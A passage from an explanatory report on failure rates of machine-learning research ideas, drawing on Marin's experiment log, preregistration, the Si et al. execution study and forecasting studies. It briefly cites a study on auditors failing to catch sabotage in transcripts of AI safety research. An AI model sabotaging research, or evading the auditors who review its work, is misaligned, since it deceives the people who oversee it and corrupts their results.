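Five of the 11 bets (45%) failed, or 73% if the mixed results also count as failures. If the three experiments with reformatted text count as one idea, which seems reasonable, 3 of 9 bets (33%) failed outright. Counting all 16 conclusions and treating every choice and measurement as a success gives a failure rate of 31%.

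Several of the mixed results are debatable. Marin concluded only that using the penalty by default "seems not harmful" and adopted it. This is a negative result by Karl and colleagues' definition because there was no improvement, but the penalty had already solved a problem elsewhere and added almost no overhead. Eight-bit arithmetic made training much faster on suitable hardware, but the model might still take longer to reach a given quality. Recomputing values slowed training considerably but let a very large model fit on fewer machines.

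The tally can only illustrate the method. A script collects the entries, people at Marin curate them by hand, and an experiment is included only if it has at least one run or report. About twenty other entries have no stated conclusion. This could push the rate either way, since people may be slow to write up a disappointing result or to declare a success. Even if the 11 bets were a random sample of Marin's ideas, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%.

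### Five failed fixes and a discarded trillion tokens

Many failures also happen within a single project that looks successful from outside. In a retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin describes how the training loss, a measure of the model's error, kept spiking. The model recovered each time, but the team was worried and started trying fixes.

The team first tightened the limit on the gradients, the signals that tell the model how to change its parameters. When that didn't work, it limited the size of the parameter changes, and then skipped any step that looked unusually large. These measures may have softened the jumps but didn't stop them. After 80,000 steps the jumps had become unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimiser's internal records and restarted, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then switched to a newer optimiser, Muon, but the loss eventually began to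 climb.

The team's sixth fix, QK-Norm, worked. It rescales some of the numbers in the part of the model that relates words to one another. The loss got worse at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and never jumped again.

By one count, five of six ideas failed. But the team stopped looking once it found one that worked, so the number of failures depends on the order in which it tried them. Other laboratories had reported that QK-Norm helped, and the team considered it at the start but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial of a 70-billion-parameter model had both trained well without it. If the team had included QK-Norm from the beginning, the log would have no failures, and it might not have recorded that QK-Norm was a good choice.

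The five failures also do not show that the team chose badly. A limit on the gradients is easy to add to a run in progress, but a change to the model's structure sets the training back for a while. Trying an unlikely fix first makes sense if it takes little enough computing time. A researcher who does this will have a higher failure rate than one who starts with the more time-consuming fix, but may waste less computing time.

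The failure that used the most compute came later. The team trained the model on about 1.07 trillion tokens in a final phase, with a falling learning rate and more high-quality text, and then discarded the result. Test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had accidentally got into the training data, and the shuffling method had put similar texts close together. The team fixed both problems and repeated the phase from the same starting point, and the average score over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. The first attempt failed at full scale, but this wasn't evidence against using better data in a final phase, which worked once the team had corrected the mistakes.

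### Setting the pass mark in advance

In 2026 Marin adopted stricter rules for one family of models. *Update moe/README.md and agent.md*, by the contributor ClassicLarry, set out two "gates" for a proposed change. To pass the first, the change must beat the baseline at two small model sizes. To pass the second, it must also beat the baseline at two larger sizes, and a curve through all four results must predict a lower loss than the baseline's at two much larger computing budgets. The larger of these budgets is about 3,500 times that of the biggest test.

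A change can make each training step more useful but slower, so the rules combine the two effects into an effective speed-up. This is how many times faster the new method reaches the baseline's final loss. Let Lb and Lv be the losses of the baseline and the new version after the same amount of computing, and let rb and rv be the numbers of tokens they process per second. If the baseline falls on Marin's fitted curve, the calculation comes down to

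speed-up = ((Lb − 1.6) / (Lv − 1.6))^10.6 × (rv / rb)

The 1.6 is an assumed floor that the loss approaches with unlimited computing. The exponent is large because the loss falls slowly as computing increases, so a tiny improvement in loss corresponds to a large difference in time.

In April 2026, Marin (2026) used the first gate to test a change to its optimiser. The change rescaled the gradients in each part of the model to the same typical size, so that no part would learn too fast or too slowly. At the smaller model size the loss rose from 3.8104 to 3.8151, a speed-up of 0.98 (a 2% slowdown). At the larger size it fell from 3.4339 to 3.4292, a speed-up of 1.03. The change had to help at both sizes to pass, so Marin logged it as a "completed negative result" and never ran the larger tests.

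A rule like this makes failures much easier to count, because nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result. The verdict can still be wrong, since Marin ran the new version only once at each size and differences this small could be chance. The change also did better at the larger size, as Xin's weight-decay idea did, which would matter if the trend continued.

The gates also make it possible to estimate a, the chance that a useless idea passes. A change with no effect would beat the baseline by luck about half the time at each size, so it would pass the first gate about one time in four and win at all four sizes about one time in 16. The requirement about larger budgets would lower that last chance a little. If 10% of ideas worked and 80% of those passed, a pass rate of about 6% for useless ideas would make roughly 40% of the successes false, so the success rate can be too high even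 in a complete log with clear rules.

The newer log also isn't a purely human record. ClassicLarry's instructions are for AI agents, which may run experiments through both gates without asking for confirmation. However, a person proposed the gradient idea, and the issue includes the prompt asking for its implementation. A comparison of human and AI judgment should count such an experiment as a human idea, even if an agent did all the work.

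### Machine-learning papers accepted before their results

The closest thing to a complete record in machine-learning publishing comes from workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* describes the first, held in 2020. Authors submitted papers that proposed an experiment without results and argued from theory or earlier evidence that it was worth doing. Reviewers judged the argument and the design, and the authors were to run the experiment after acceptance.

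The organisers of the preregistration workshops blamed the lack of negative results on the habit of rewarding only better scores, and they wanted to change what researchers are rewarded for. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues held another workshop in 2021 (*The pre-registration workshop*), after the one in 2020 and a smaller trial in computer vision. They noted that preregistration was widely used in medicine and psychology, but that machine learning had little experience of it.

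The proceedings of the first workshop, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, edited by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), contain 23 papers. There seems to be no tally of how many confirmed their authors' hypotheses. A useful tally would include only papers with a hypothesis that could fail. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* clearly has one, but *FedPerf: A Practitioners' Guide to Performance of Federated Learning Algorithms* sounds more like a comparison of existing options, so it should probably be left out for the same reason as Marin's choice of tokenizer. The tally would also have to include any accepted proposals that the authors never completed, because people may be more likely to abandon an experiment that is going badly.

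The workshops' reviewers favour proposals with convincing arguments, which probably raises the success rate. A full tally could therefore show how often carefully argued ideas fail, but it would probably understate the failure rate for typical ideas.

### Registered reports in psychology

Psychology has numbers that the workshops lack. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before the results are known. Hypotheses failed to find support in 4% of the ordinary papers and 56% of the registered reports.

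The earlier formula for published papers can show how selective publication would have to be to produce this difference. Suppose that psychologists' hypotheses and tests were the same in both groups, and that the registered reports revealed the true share of positive results. To raise that share from 44% to 96%, a positive result would need to be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. The Stanford follow-up of social-science studies described earlier found that strong results were only about 3 times as likely to be published as null results.

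Publication alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In an ordinary paper, researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked, which turns some negative results into positive ones before the paper reaches a journal. A registered report largely prevents this because the analysis is part of the plan. Mellor's *Preregistration Templates Special Issue Editorial* cites research linking preregistration to less of this practice and to the reporting of null results. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about, or to check earlier findings they doubt. In that case, the 44% would be too low for psychology as a whole.

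The comparison is still some of the clearest evidence that a literature can be full of successes even when attempts often fail. It is weak evidence about the failure rate in machine learning, where ideas are much easier to test and drop.

### What the records imply for research ideas in general

All these records begin after some ideas have already been rejected. Product managers choose what goes into a live test, Marin's researchers decide what deserves an issue, and reviewers choose among preregistered proposals. If those people have any skill, the ideas they reject are worse on average than the ones they accept, so the failure rate for all ideas should be higher than the rates in these records.

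The live tests show that experienced teams can fail most of the time with ideas they have already selected and built, but they don't measure how often a new optimiser or a new kind of neural network fails. The failure rate for machine-learning experiments isn't necessarily higher than 90%, the median for the product tests. A researcher working on a new problem may face a much weaker baseline than Bing's engineers do, and a small improvement in a benchmark score may be easier to get than a change in how millions of people behave.

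Marin's log contains the right kind of idea for that question, but has too few stated outcomes to answer it. It is mainly useful for showing what a better estimate would need: a list of bets that includes the unfinished ones, a success threshold set in advance, and a note of who had each idea. With a few hundred such bets from several laboratories, researchers could compare failure rates for different kinds of ideas, such as changes to training data and changes to the optimiser. A single rate for all machine-learning ideas would still depend on how many of each kind people tried.

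## What happened when researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid other people to carry out 43 untested ideas, 19 from human researchers and 24 from a language model. They mainly wanted to compare the two sources, but the 19 human ideas are also the closest thing to a controlled measurement of how ordinary machine-learning ideas turn out before anyone has filtered them. On average, the human ideas produced mixed results, and reviewers scored the papers below the standard of a major conference.

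### How the study worked

The ideas came from an earlier experiment. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and asked each to write up one new idea. Most were doctoral students, and all had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. They chose from seven topics, such as making models' answers more factual. Every idea had to be about prompting, which means changing the text a language model receives rather than training the model. Prompting experiments need little computing, so other people could carry them out later.

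The writers filled in a template with sections for the motivation, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 AI model from Anthropic, produced ideas on the same topics with the same template. A language model then put all the proposals into one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal who had produced them.

For the second study, Si and colleagues signed up 66 researchers. Each named some preferred topics and received a randomly chosen, anonymised idea from one of them. They had three months and earned $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for finishing. Forty-three finished, after an average of 103 hours each, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages.

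The executors could change details such as the datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per project, and the organisers checked each one. One project ended early because the idea was so vague that the executor had to invent the method.

Finally, 58 reviewers, who didn't know which ideas were human, scored the papers on ten-point scales. Each project got four or five reviews.

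### What the average human idea achieved

Before execution, reviewers gave the 19 human ideas an average of 4.83 for expected effectiveness. After execution, reviewers who could see the results gave them an average of 4.78, slightly below the 5 that stood for "Mixed results" on their form. A 5 means that the method beats the baselines on some datasets or measures but not consistently, and that the gains "tend to be very small and not significant." A 3 means that the method is mostly on par with the baselines. A 6 is the lowest score for noticeable improvements, and it means they appear only on some datasets.

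The two averages are nearly the same, but the first is a forecast, in which a 5 meant some chance of a marginal or inconsistent improvement. Reviewers expected little from the human ideas and were about right on average, although their forecasts barely predicted which ideas would do well.

The average overall score fell from 4.60 to 3.97. On this scale, 4 means "Ok but not good enough, rejection for major AI conferences", 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold, and 6 is marginally above it. The overall score probably fell more than the effectiveness score because a finished paper has faults that a proposal can't have yet. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects paid much more attention to experimental rigour, and noticed missing baselines and analyses that reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

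The study doesn't count how many projects beat their strongest baseline, but the spread of the scores allows a rough estimate of the failure rate. Individual effectiveness scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 2.11. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a little under 40% of them were 6 or more. The share of projects that averaged 6 or more is probably smaller, because averaging several reviews pulls scores towards the middle. So if success means a noticeable improvement over the baselines, probably 60% or more of the human ideas failed. By the same method, only about one in six of the overall scores was 6 or more.

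The study prints three randomly chosen human projects in full, and they turned out very differently. The most successful tried to make a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, by using several copies of the model to screen questions and answers. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons fell to between 25% and 27%, about the same as guessing and lower than with any competing method. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 3 percentage points. Reviewers had expected an effectiveness score of 4.0 and gave the finished project 7.0.

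Another project broke mathematics problems into parts and gave the model solved examples of similar parts. In 10 of the paper's 12 comparisons, this did worse than simply asking the model. With GPT-4, accuracy on one set of problems dropped from 58% to 43%. Reviewers gave the project 2.6 for effectiveness. The paper's abstract still reports that the method "improves accuracy", though the executor was paid regardless of the result.

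The third project is harder to classify. It involved putting the same question to a model in several languages and having the model decline to answer if the replies disagreed. The best score improved in four of six languages and got worse in the other two, and reviewers gave the project 5.8 for effectiveness. However, the proposal had called for a comparison with existing ways of deciding when to decline, and the executor compared the method only with the same models used without it, so it is unclear whether the method beat its strongest competitor. The method also got credit for declining questions it would have got wrong, which the plain models could not earn. To count the successes among the 19 papers reliably, someone would have to check every baseline, as McGreivy and Hakim did for fluid equations.

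### Why the AI ideas' scores fell further

The AI ideas started well ahead of the human ones and ended slightly behind.

| Average score | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

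The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, but the final difference between the groups is not significant when each idea is one data point. For effectiveness, before any correction for testing four measures, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time if the two kinds of idea were equally good. Si and colleagues also ran the test with each of the 181 reviews as a data point, and the human ideas then scored significantly higher on everything in the table except novelty. That test is less convincing because five reviews of one project provide much less evidence about human ideas in general than reviews of five different projects.

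Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. This probably favoured the AI ideas, because choosing the best-sounding of many proposals favours those that sound better than they are. The model generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and the study used the most promising. Each human writer submitted one idea.

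Some of the fall was probably also due to luck. The 24 AI ideas in the execution study had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with 5.48 for all 49 top-ranked AI ideas in the earlier study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average when measured again. If both groups had started at their averages from the earlier study, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores would have fallen about 1 point more than the human ideas' scores, instead of 1.8 points more.

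A smaller problem was that the AI proposals often called for experiments that were too expensive. In six of the 24 AI projects, the researchers carrying them out replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Excluding those six projects barely changed the results.

The comparison is also weak evidence about current AI systems. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), newer models each carried out 50 of their own ideas, and each model's best idea beat the baseline.

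### How typical the human ideas were

The writers may not have submitted their best ideas. In a survey after the earlier study, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had theirs. The writers had ten days for the task. On average, they spent 5.5 hours on it and ranked their submitted idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The survey asked the writers to compare their submitted ideas only with ideas they had worked on. If their ratings are right, the submitted ideas were about as good as those researchers normally spend time on, so the study is useful for estimating a typical failure rate, but not how often researchers' best ideas fail. The ratings may be too generous, since the writers were comparing an untested idea with old ones whose flaws they already knew. The writers had some incentive to try hard, because the five ideas that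 reviewers scored highest each won $1,000. But the prizes rewarded ideas that sounded good, whether or not they would work.

The 23 people who dropped out are a more serious problem. According to Si and colleagues, one left because the idea was vague and the rest left for personal reasons. But someone whose experiment is going badly may more readily decide they are too busy to continue. If ten of the dropouts had human ideas that would have scored an average of 3 for effectiveness, including them would have lowered the human average from 4.78 to about 4.2.

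The sample is also small. The 85 reviews of human ideas cover only 19 projects, so the margin of error on the average effectiveness score is wider than the roughly 0.45 points either way that 85 independent reviews would give.

Some of the ideas may have failed because of poor execution. Reviewers gave the human projects an average of 5.4 for soundness, between "Somewhat unsound" and "Reasonably sound". The executors had published about 15 papers on average, but half of those assigned human ideas had published five or fewer. The person who proposed an idea might also have found a better way to make it work.

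The results may not apply to other kinds of machine learning either. A new prompt is much easier to test than a new optimiser, and the organisers wanted ideas that one person could carry out within three months. Ideas that need large training runs could fail at a different rate.

### What random assignment leaves out

The study randomly assigned each executor an idea before there were any results, and every finished project went to reviewers whether or not the method worked. In the earlier model of selective publication, this makes q1 and q0 equal, so positive and negative results have the same chance of appearing. Random assignment also stopped executors from picking the ideas that looked best to them. Selection could still have occurred, mainly through dropouts.

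Under the same rules, researchers couldn't choose the idea, change its method substantially or swap it for a better one, all of which they normally do when pursuing their own ideas. Each limit affects the failure rate differently.

Researchers who can choose will work on the ideas they think are more promising. If they judge correctly, those ideas should fail less often than a random sample. The writers in the earlier study did choose which idea to submit, but most chose within days and without running a pilot.

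Revision can turn a failing idea into one that works. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. They traced eight projects step by step, using the researchers' own explanations. One project tried to train a model to describe tables in words, using only a few hundred examples. The researchers started with an existing type of network that can either generate a word or copy one from the table. They realised that so few examples could teach the network to copy but not to write fluent sentences, so they kept the copying part and replaced the rest with a language model that had already learned to write.

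The execution study's rules would probably have forbidden that replacement as a change to the method. The original idea would have gone to reviewers unchanged and might well have scored as a failure. The failure rate among the 19 human projects therefore measures how often first versions of ideas fail. Li and Chen show that revision can matter a great deal, but eight projects with well-documented histories can't show how often it makes a failing idea succeed.

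Dropping a failing idea saves time. The 19 human projects took more than 2,100 hours in total. A researcher who saw accuracy fall from 58% to 43% in an afternoon's pilot would probably have moved on, and could have used the remaining hours to try many other ideas. Someone who works this way may have a higher failure rate than the executors did and still find more good ideas per year.

A follow-up experiment could measure how much these freedoms help by randomly splitting ideas into two groups and comparing the results. Authors would get the ideas in one group back and could revise or replace them, while other researchers would carry out the rest under the original rules. Both groups of researchers would need the same number of hours and would have to report everything they tried.

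## Whether researchers can tell in advance which ideas will work

Letting researchers choose their own ideas can lower the failure rate only if they can tell which ideas are likely to work. A high failure rate could mean that ideas are so hard to judge that researchers choose almost at random, but it could also mean that researchers knowingly try long shots. An idea with a 5% chance of working is worth a week of effort if success would be worth more than 20 weeks of effort.

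Asking people to predict results they haven't seen can help separate these explanations. The reviewers in the execution study did this when they scored the proposals, but their scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. Other studies have asked people to pick which of two or three options would do best.

### Choosing between two published ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of two competing ideas had worked better. Each pair came from a conference paper that had compared the two ideas on at least three benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The winner was the idea that did better on more of them. Participants read a detailed description of each idea without the results.

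The human test used 45 pairs of ideas from language-processing research, on topics such as reasoning and efficiency. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who had published about 19 papers on average. Excluding three answers from people who had already read both ideas left 222 predictions. The experts' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as flipping a coin. With so few pairs, the true accuracy of such a vote could be from about 35% to 63%. Experts may therefore have modest skill at predicting which idea will work, but not enough to replace most experiments.

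They also picked out the most accurate expert on each topic after seeing the answers, and these five experts together scored 60.0%. Luck could easily explain this score, so it is weak evidence that some researchers judge ideas better than others. If five people each guessed on nine pairs by flipping a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The experts' answers weren't fully independent, which makes a lucky high score less likely, but 60% is still unremarkable.

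On average, the experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. This is less agreement than it seems, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time.

Published results do follow patterns that a model can learn, though the experts made little use of them. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up related papers. This system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. Its seven-pair lead over the experts could be luck, but it also got 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs right. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on results from published leaderboards. It got 77.1% of their own test pairs right, and another version got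 67.5% of pairs from Wen and colleagues right.

Some of these patterns may reflect publishing habits more than what works. Papers usually report that their own method wins, so a model could do well by recognising which description sounds like the new method. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind, such as favouring newer or longer ideas, and found only slight biases. They also tested their system on 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and their baselines, using projects that Si and colleagues had paid people to carry out. It got 21 right (63.6%). But many of those ideas probably failed to beat their baselines, so always choosing the baseline might have worked about as well.

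The experts' 48.9% may understate what researchers can do. They spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard, since Wen and colleagues call them "challenging" and their system did worse on them than on the full set. The ideas also came from published papers, which leave out many of the ideas that failed badly, and those should be the easiest to reject.

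Some of the published results used as the answer key may also have been wrong. An expert who rightly suspects that a well-tuned baseline would win is marked wrong if the paper used a badly tuned one. If a fifth of the published winners were wrong, someone who picked the better idea 70% of the time would score only 62%.

### Choosing between very different recipes

Researchers do better when the options differ more. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave ten machine-learning researchers 50 questions each. Each question described an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a model on it, which could differ in network design, optimiser or both. The correct answer was the recipe that came out ahead across ten repeats with different random starting points. Guessing would give 33%, but the researchers averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%.

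Ren and colleagues describe the accuracy of language models on questions with k choices as

accuracy = a + (1 − a)/k

where a is the share of questions a model can answer with certainty, while it guesses on the rest. Applied to the average human score, the formula gives a value for a of about a quarter. The researchers did as well as someone who was certain of one answer in four and guessed the other three.

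This is real foresight, but much of it may be spotting bad settings. The recipes were random combinations, so they included some that an experienced researcher would never propose. A simple decision tree that relied mainly on learning rates and the type of optimiser got 61.8% right. In ordinary research, people reject such recipes before they count as ideas, so the remaining choices are closer in quality.

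Researchers may be good at rejecting poor options and bad at ranking plausible ones. That could explain why they beat chance here but not on the published pairs, and why an idea can look sensible to everyone and still fail. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The best language models scored about 76% on the full set of 500 questions. Their advantage was much smaller, or absent, on questions about network design. The leading models scored about 60% on these, while the best human score was 65%, though that score was based on a small number of questions.

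### Agreement without accuracy

People can agree about which idea is better and all be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed pairs of web pages from real A/B tests to 15 practitioners who had run such tests for at least two years. Each judged 50 pairs, all from tests with statistically significant results. The original page had won in half of the pairs and the changed page in the other half.

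The 15 practitioners were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right for 24 of the 50 pairs, and the predictions they were most confident about were right 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed with one another much more often than chance would predict. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. If they chose each kind of page about equally often, two practitioners gave the same answer for roughly 77% of the pairs on average.

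Because their judgments overlapped so much, 15 practitioners provided little more information than one. For n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 15 people and a correlation of 0.54, this is about 1.8.

The balanced selection may make the practitioners look worse than they would in practice. The changed page won 122 of the 152 significant tests in the catalogue that Dooskin used, so a set with equal numbers of wins and losses contains a far larger share of losses than the catalogue does. Practitioners with the same taste as the designers would tend to choose the changed page whether it won or lost, and would score about 50%. Dooskin also works for a company that sells predictions of A/B tests, and declares this conflict of interest.

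An older survey had a similar result. According to Dooskin, Kohavi asked more than 200 practitioners to predict the results of eight real tests and offered a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3 correct. Dooskin calls this chance, which is about right if each question had three possible answers. The low success rates of live product tests are therefore not surprising, since even practitioners have trouble predicting which ideas will work.

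*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that Anthropic released in August 2026, measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The estimated agreement among the human researchers was 77%, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5, the best model tested. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores show how well people and models match human preferences, but not whether people are better at choosing research.

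The 77% is also a result of careful selection. Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when researchers were strongly confident in their judgments after discussion. The final benchmark also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points.

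This selection makes sense for a benchmark of human preferences, because a model can't match a preference that humans don't share. It also means that the 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of the 92 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

The discussions also showed why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. An experiment could settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal.

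*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also measured agreement. Ten people chose between a research direction a paper's authors had recommended and an alternative, and picked the recommended one 58 times out of 95 (61.1%). The authors presumably knew their subject well, but their recommendation isn't evidence that the direction succeeded.

The A/B-test practitioners agreed with one another about as often as the TASTE researchers did, yet they were right no more often than chance. Safety researchers may be much more accurate, but their agreement with one another can't establish that they are.

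### Predicting how much a change will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict the score after a change, rather than just pick a winner. The study used eight small tasks from past data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three AI models proposed 288 changes to existing solutions, wrote the code and ran it. Five models then predicted the new scores from the old score, the code and a description of the change.

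The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half the variance in the results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated the size of large changes.

Forecasts this good could save a lot of computing. If predictions and results roughly follow bell curves, the idea with the highest forecast should on average beat the average idea by about √R² times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. The forecast for a particular idea can still be badly wrong. In the dog-breed task, Opus 5.5 predicted that a stronger limit on the model's parameters would make the score considerably worse, but the score improved by almost as much as it was predicted to worsen.

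These results don't measure how often machine-learning ideas fail, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse. They wanted a balanced range of outcomes from plausible changes, not sabotage. Of the ideas meant to help, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's did, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Even these figures are a poor guide to ordinary research, since the starting solutions were average and left plenty of room for improvement.

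The study included no human forecasters, and it ran each change only once, for at most 15 minutes. Some prediction error is unavoidable because two correct implementations of the same idea can score differently, as *TasteVal* (2026) points out. The results show that the outcomes of small experiments can be fairly predictable, but this may not hold for training a large language model, where a good forecast would save far more money.

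### How foresight changes the failure rate

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work, and can't test them all. If she selects half of them at random, she will test about 50 good ideas and 450 bad ones, so about 10% of her tests will succeed. Now suppose she uses her judgment instead, and selects 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. She will test 70 good ideas and 270 bad ones, so about 21% of her tests will succeed.

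Her judgment doubles her success rate and saves her 160 tests. But nearly four in five of the ideas she tests still fail, and she never tries 30 ideas that would have worked.

The general rule is

odds of success after filtering = odds before × (share of good ideas passed / share of bad ideas passed)

Here the odds before filtering are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 70/30 gives 7 to 27, a probability of 21%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for better and worse filters.

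| Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Success rate of tested ideas | Failure rate of tested ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% | 86% |
| 70% | 30% | 21% | 79% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 69% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The first column also shows how often such a filter would pick the good idea from a pair of one good and one bad, if it guessed whenever it passed or rejected both. A researcher who got 70% of such pairs right would be much more accurate than the experts Wen and colleagues tested, yet most of her experiments would still fail. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence of poor judgment when good ideas are rare.

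A researcher's failure rate also depends on the ideas she has to choose from. If only 5% of them were good, and she picked 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, 11% of her picks would succeed. Two researchers with equally good judgment can have very different failure rates if one works on a harder problem or proposes worse ideas.

A second filter helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If the researcher in the example applied another filter that kept 70% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, with errors independent of the first, 49 good ideas and 81 bad ones would remain, and her success rate would rise to 38%. Asking a colleague with the same training may help much less, since the A/B practitioners mostly made the same mistakes. A pilot should be more useful because it provides new evidence.

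Experiments with AI agents give some evidence that promising ideas can be identified before they are fully tested. *AI Research Preference Models* gave an agent a filter for choosing which of its solutions to run. When the filter only read the plans, the code and earlier results, the agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the filter could also run small pilots, the average score rose to 0.729.

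The beginning of a full run can serve the same purpose. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. In groups of related runs, continuing only the run with the best forecast gave nearly the best final result and needed at least a third less training than keeping the current leaders did. But no method reliably identified the runs that would eventually fail. Early results can also mislead when a change takes effect late. In one set of 36 such comparisons, keeping the current leader was right only 46% of the time, while two models that read a description of the change got every comparison right.

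### Forecasting one's own experiments

Most of these tests ask people to judge strangers' ideas from a short description. Researchers usually choose among their own ideas, after weeks of reading and earlier experiments, and they may know about problems that no summary mentions. Their accuracy in everyday decisions may therefore differ from 48.9%.

The little evidence there is suggests that researchers are often wrong about their own work too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, predicted the main results of each of six experiments and were often wrong. The reported accuracy is an average over all forecasters, so the person running each experiment may have done better than the others.

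Testing whether researchers can pick the better of two ideas can't show whether they knowingly try ideas that are unlikely to work. A researcher might not be able to tell which idea is better but still know, correctly, that each has a 10% chance of working. The reviewers in the execution study seem to have been in roughly this position, since they expected little from the human ideas and were right on average.

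Natural scientists appear to have a good sense of which results they can predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The A/B practitioners' confident answers, by contrast, were no more accurate than their other answers.

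It isn't clear which group machine-learning researchers resemble more. They could find out by writing down a probability of success before each experiment. If one in ten of the ideas they give a 10% chance works, their failures come mostly from risks they understood, but the same success rate among ideas they give a 70% chance would mean they are badly overconfident.

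## What happens when published methods are tested again

The forecasting tests treated published results as the correct answers, but published gains often shrink or disappear when other researchers test the methods again. Researchers can retest a method in three ways. They can rerun the original code on the same data to see whether it gives the reported numbers, or write new code from the paper's description. They can also compare the method with well-tuned alternatives, giving each the same data and computing power and tuning each with similar care.

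Only a comparison under equal conditions tests whether the idea was good. Rerunning the earlier test of a pause in the learning rate would repeat its unfair advantage, since the pause had ten tries and the usual schedule had one. A failed rerun is also weak evidence against an idea, because the cause may be a missing file.

### Rerunning code and rebuilding methods

Reruns often fail even when the code and data are public. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arvan, Pina and Parde tried eight such language-processing papers in 2022 and could reproduce only two.

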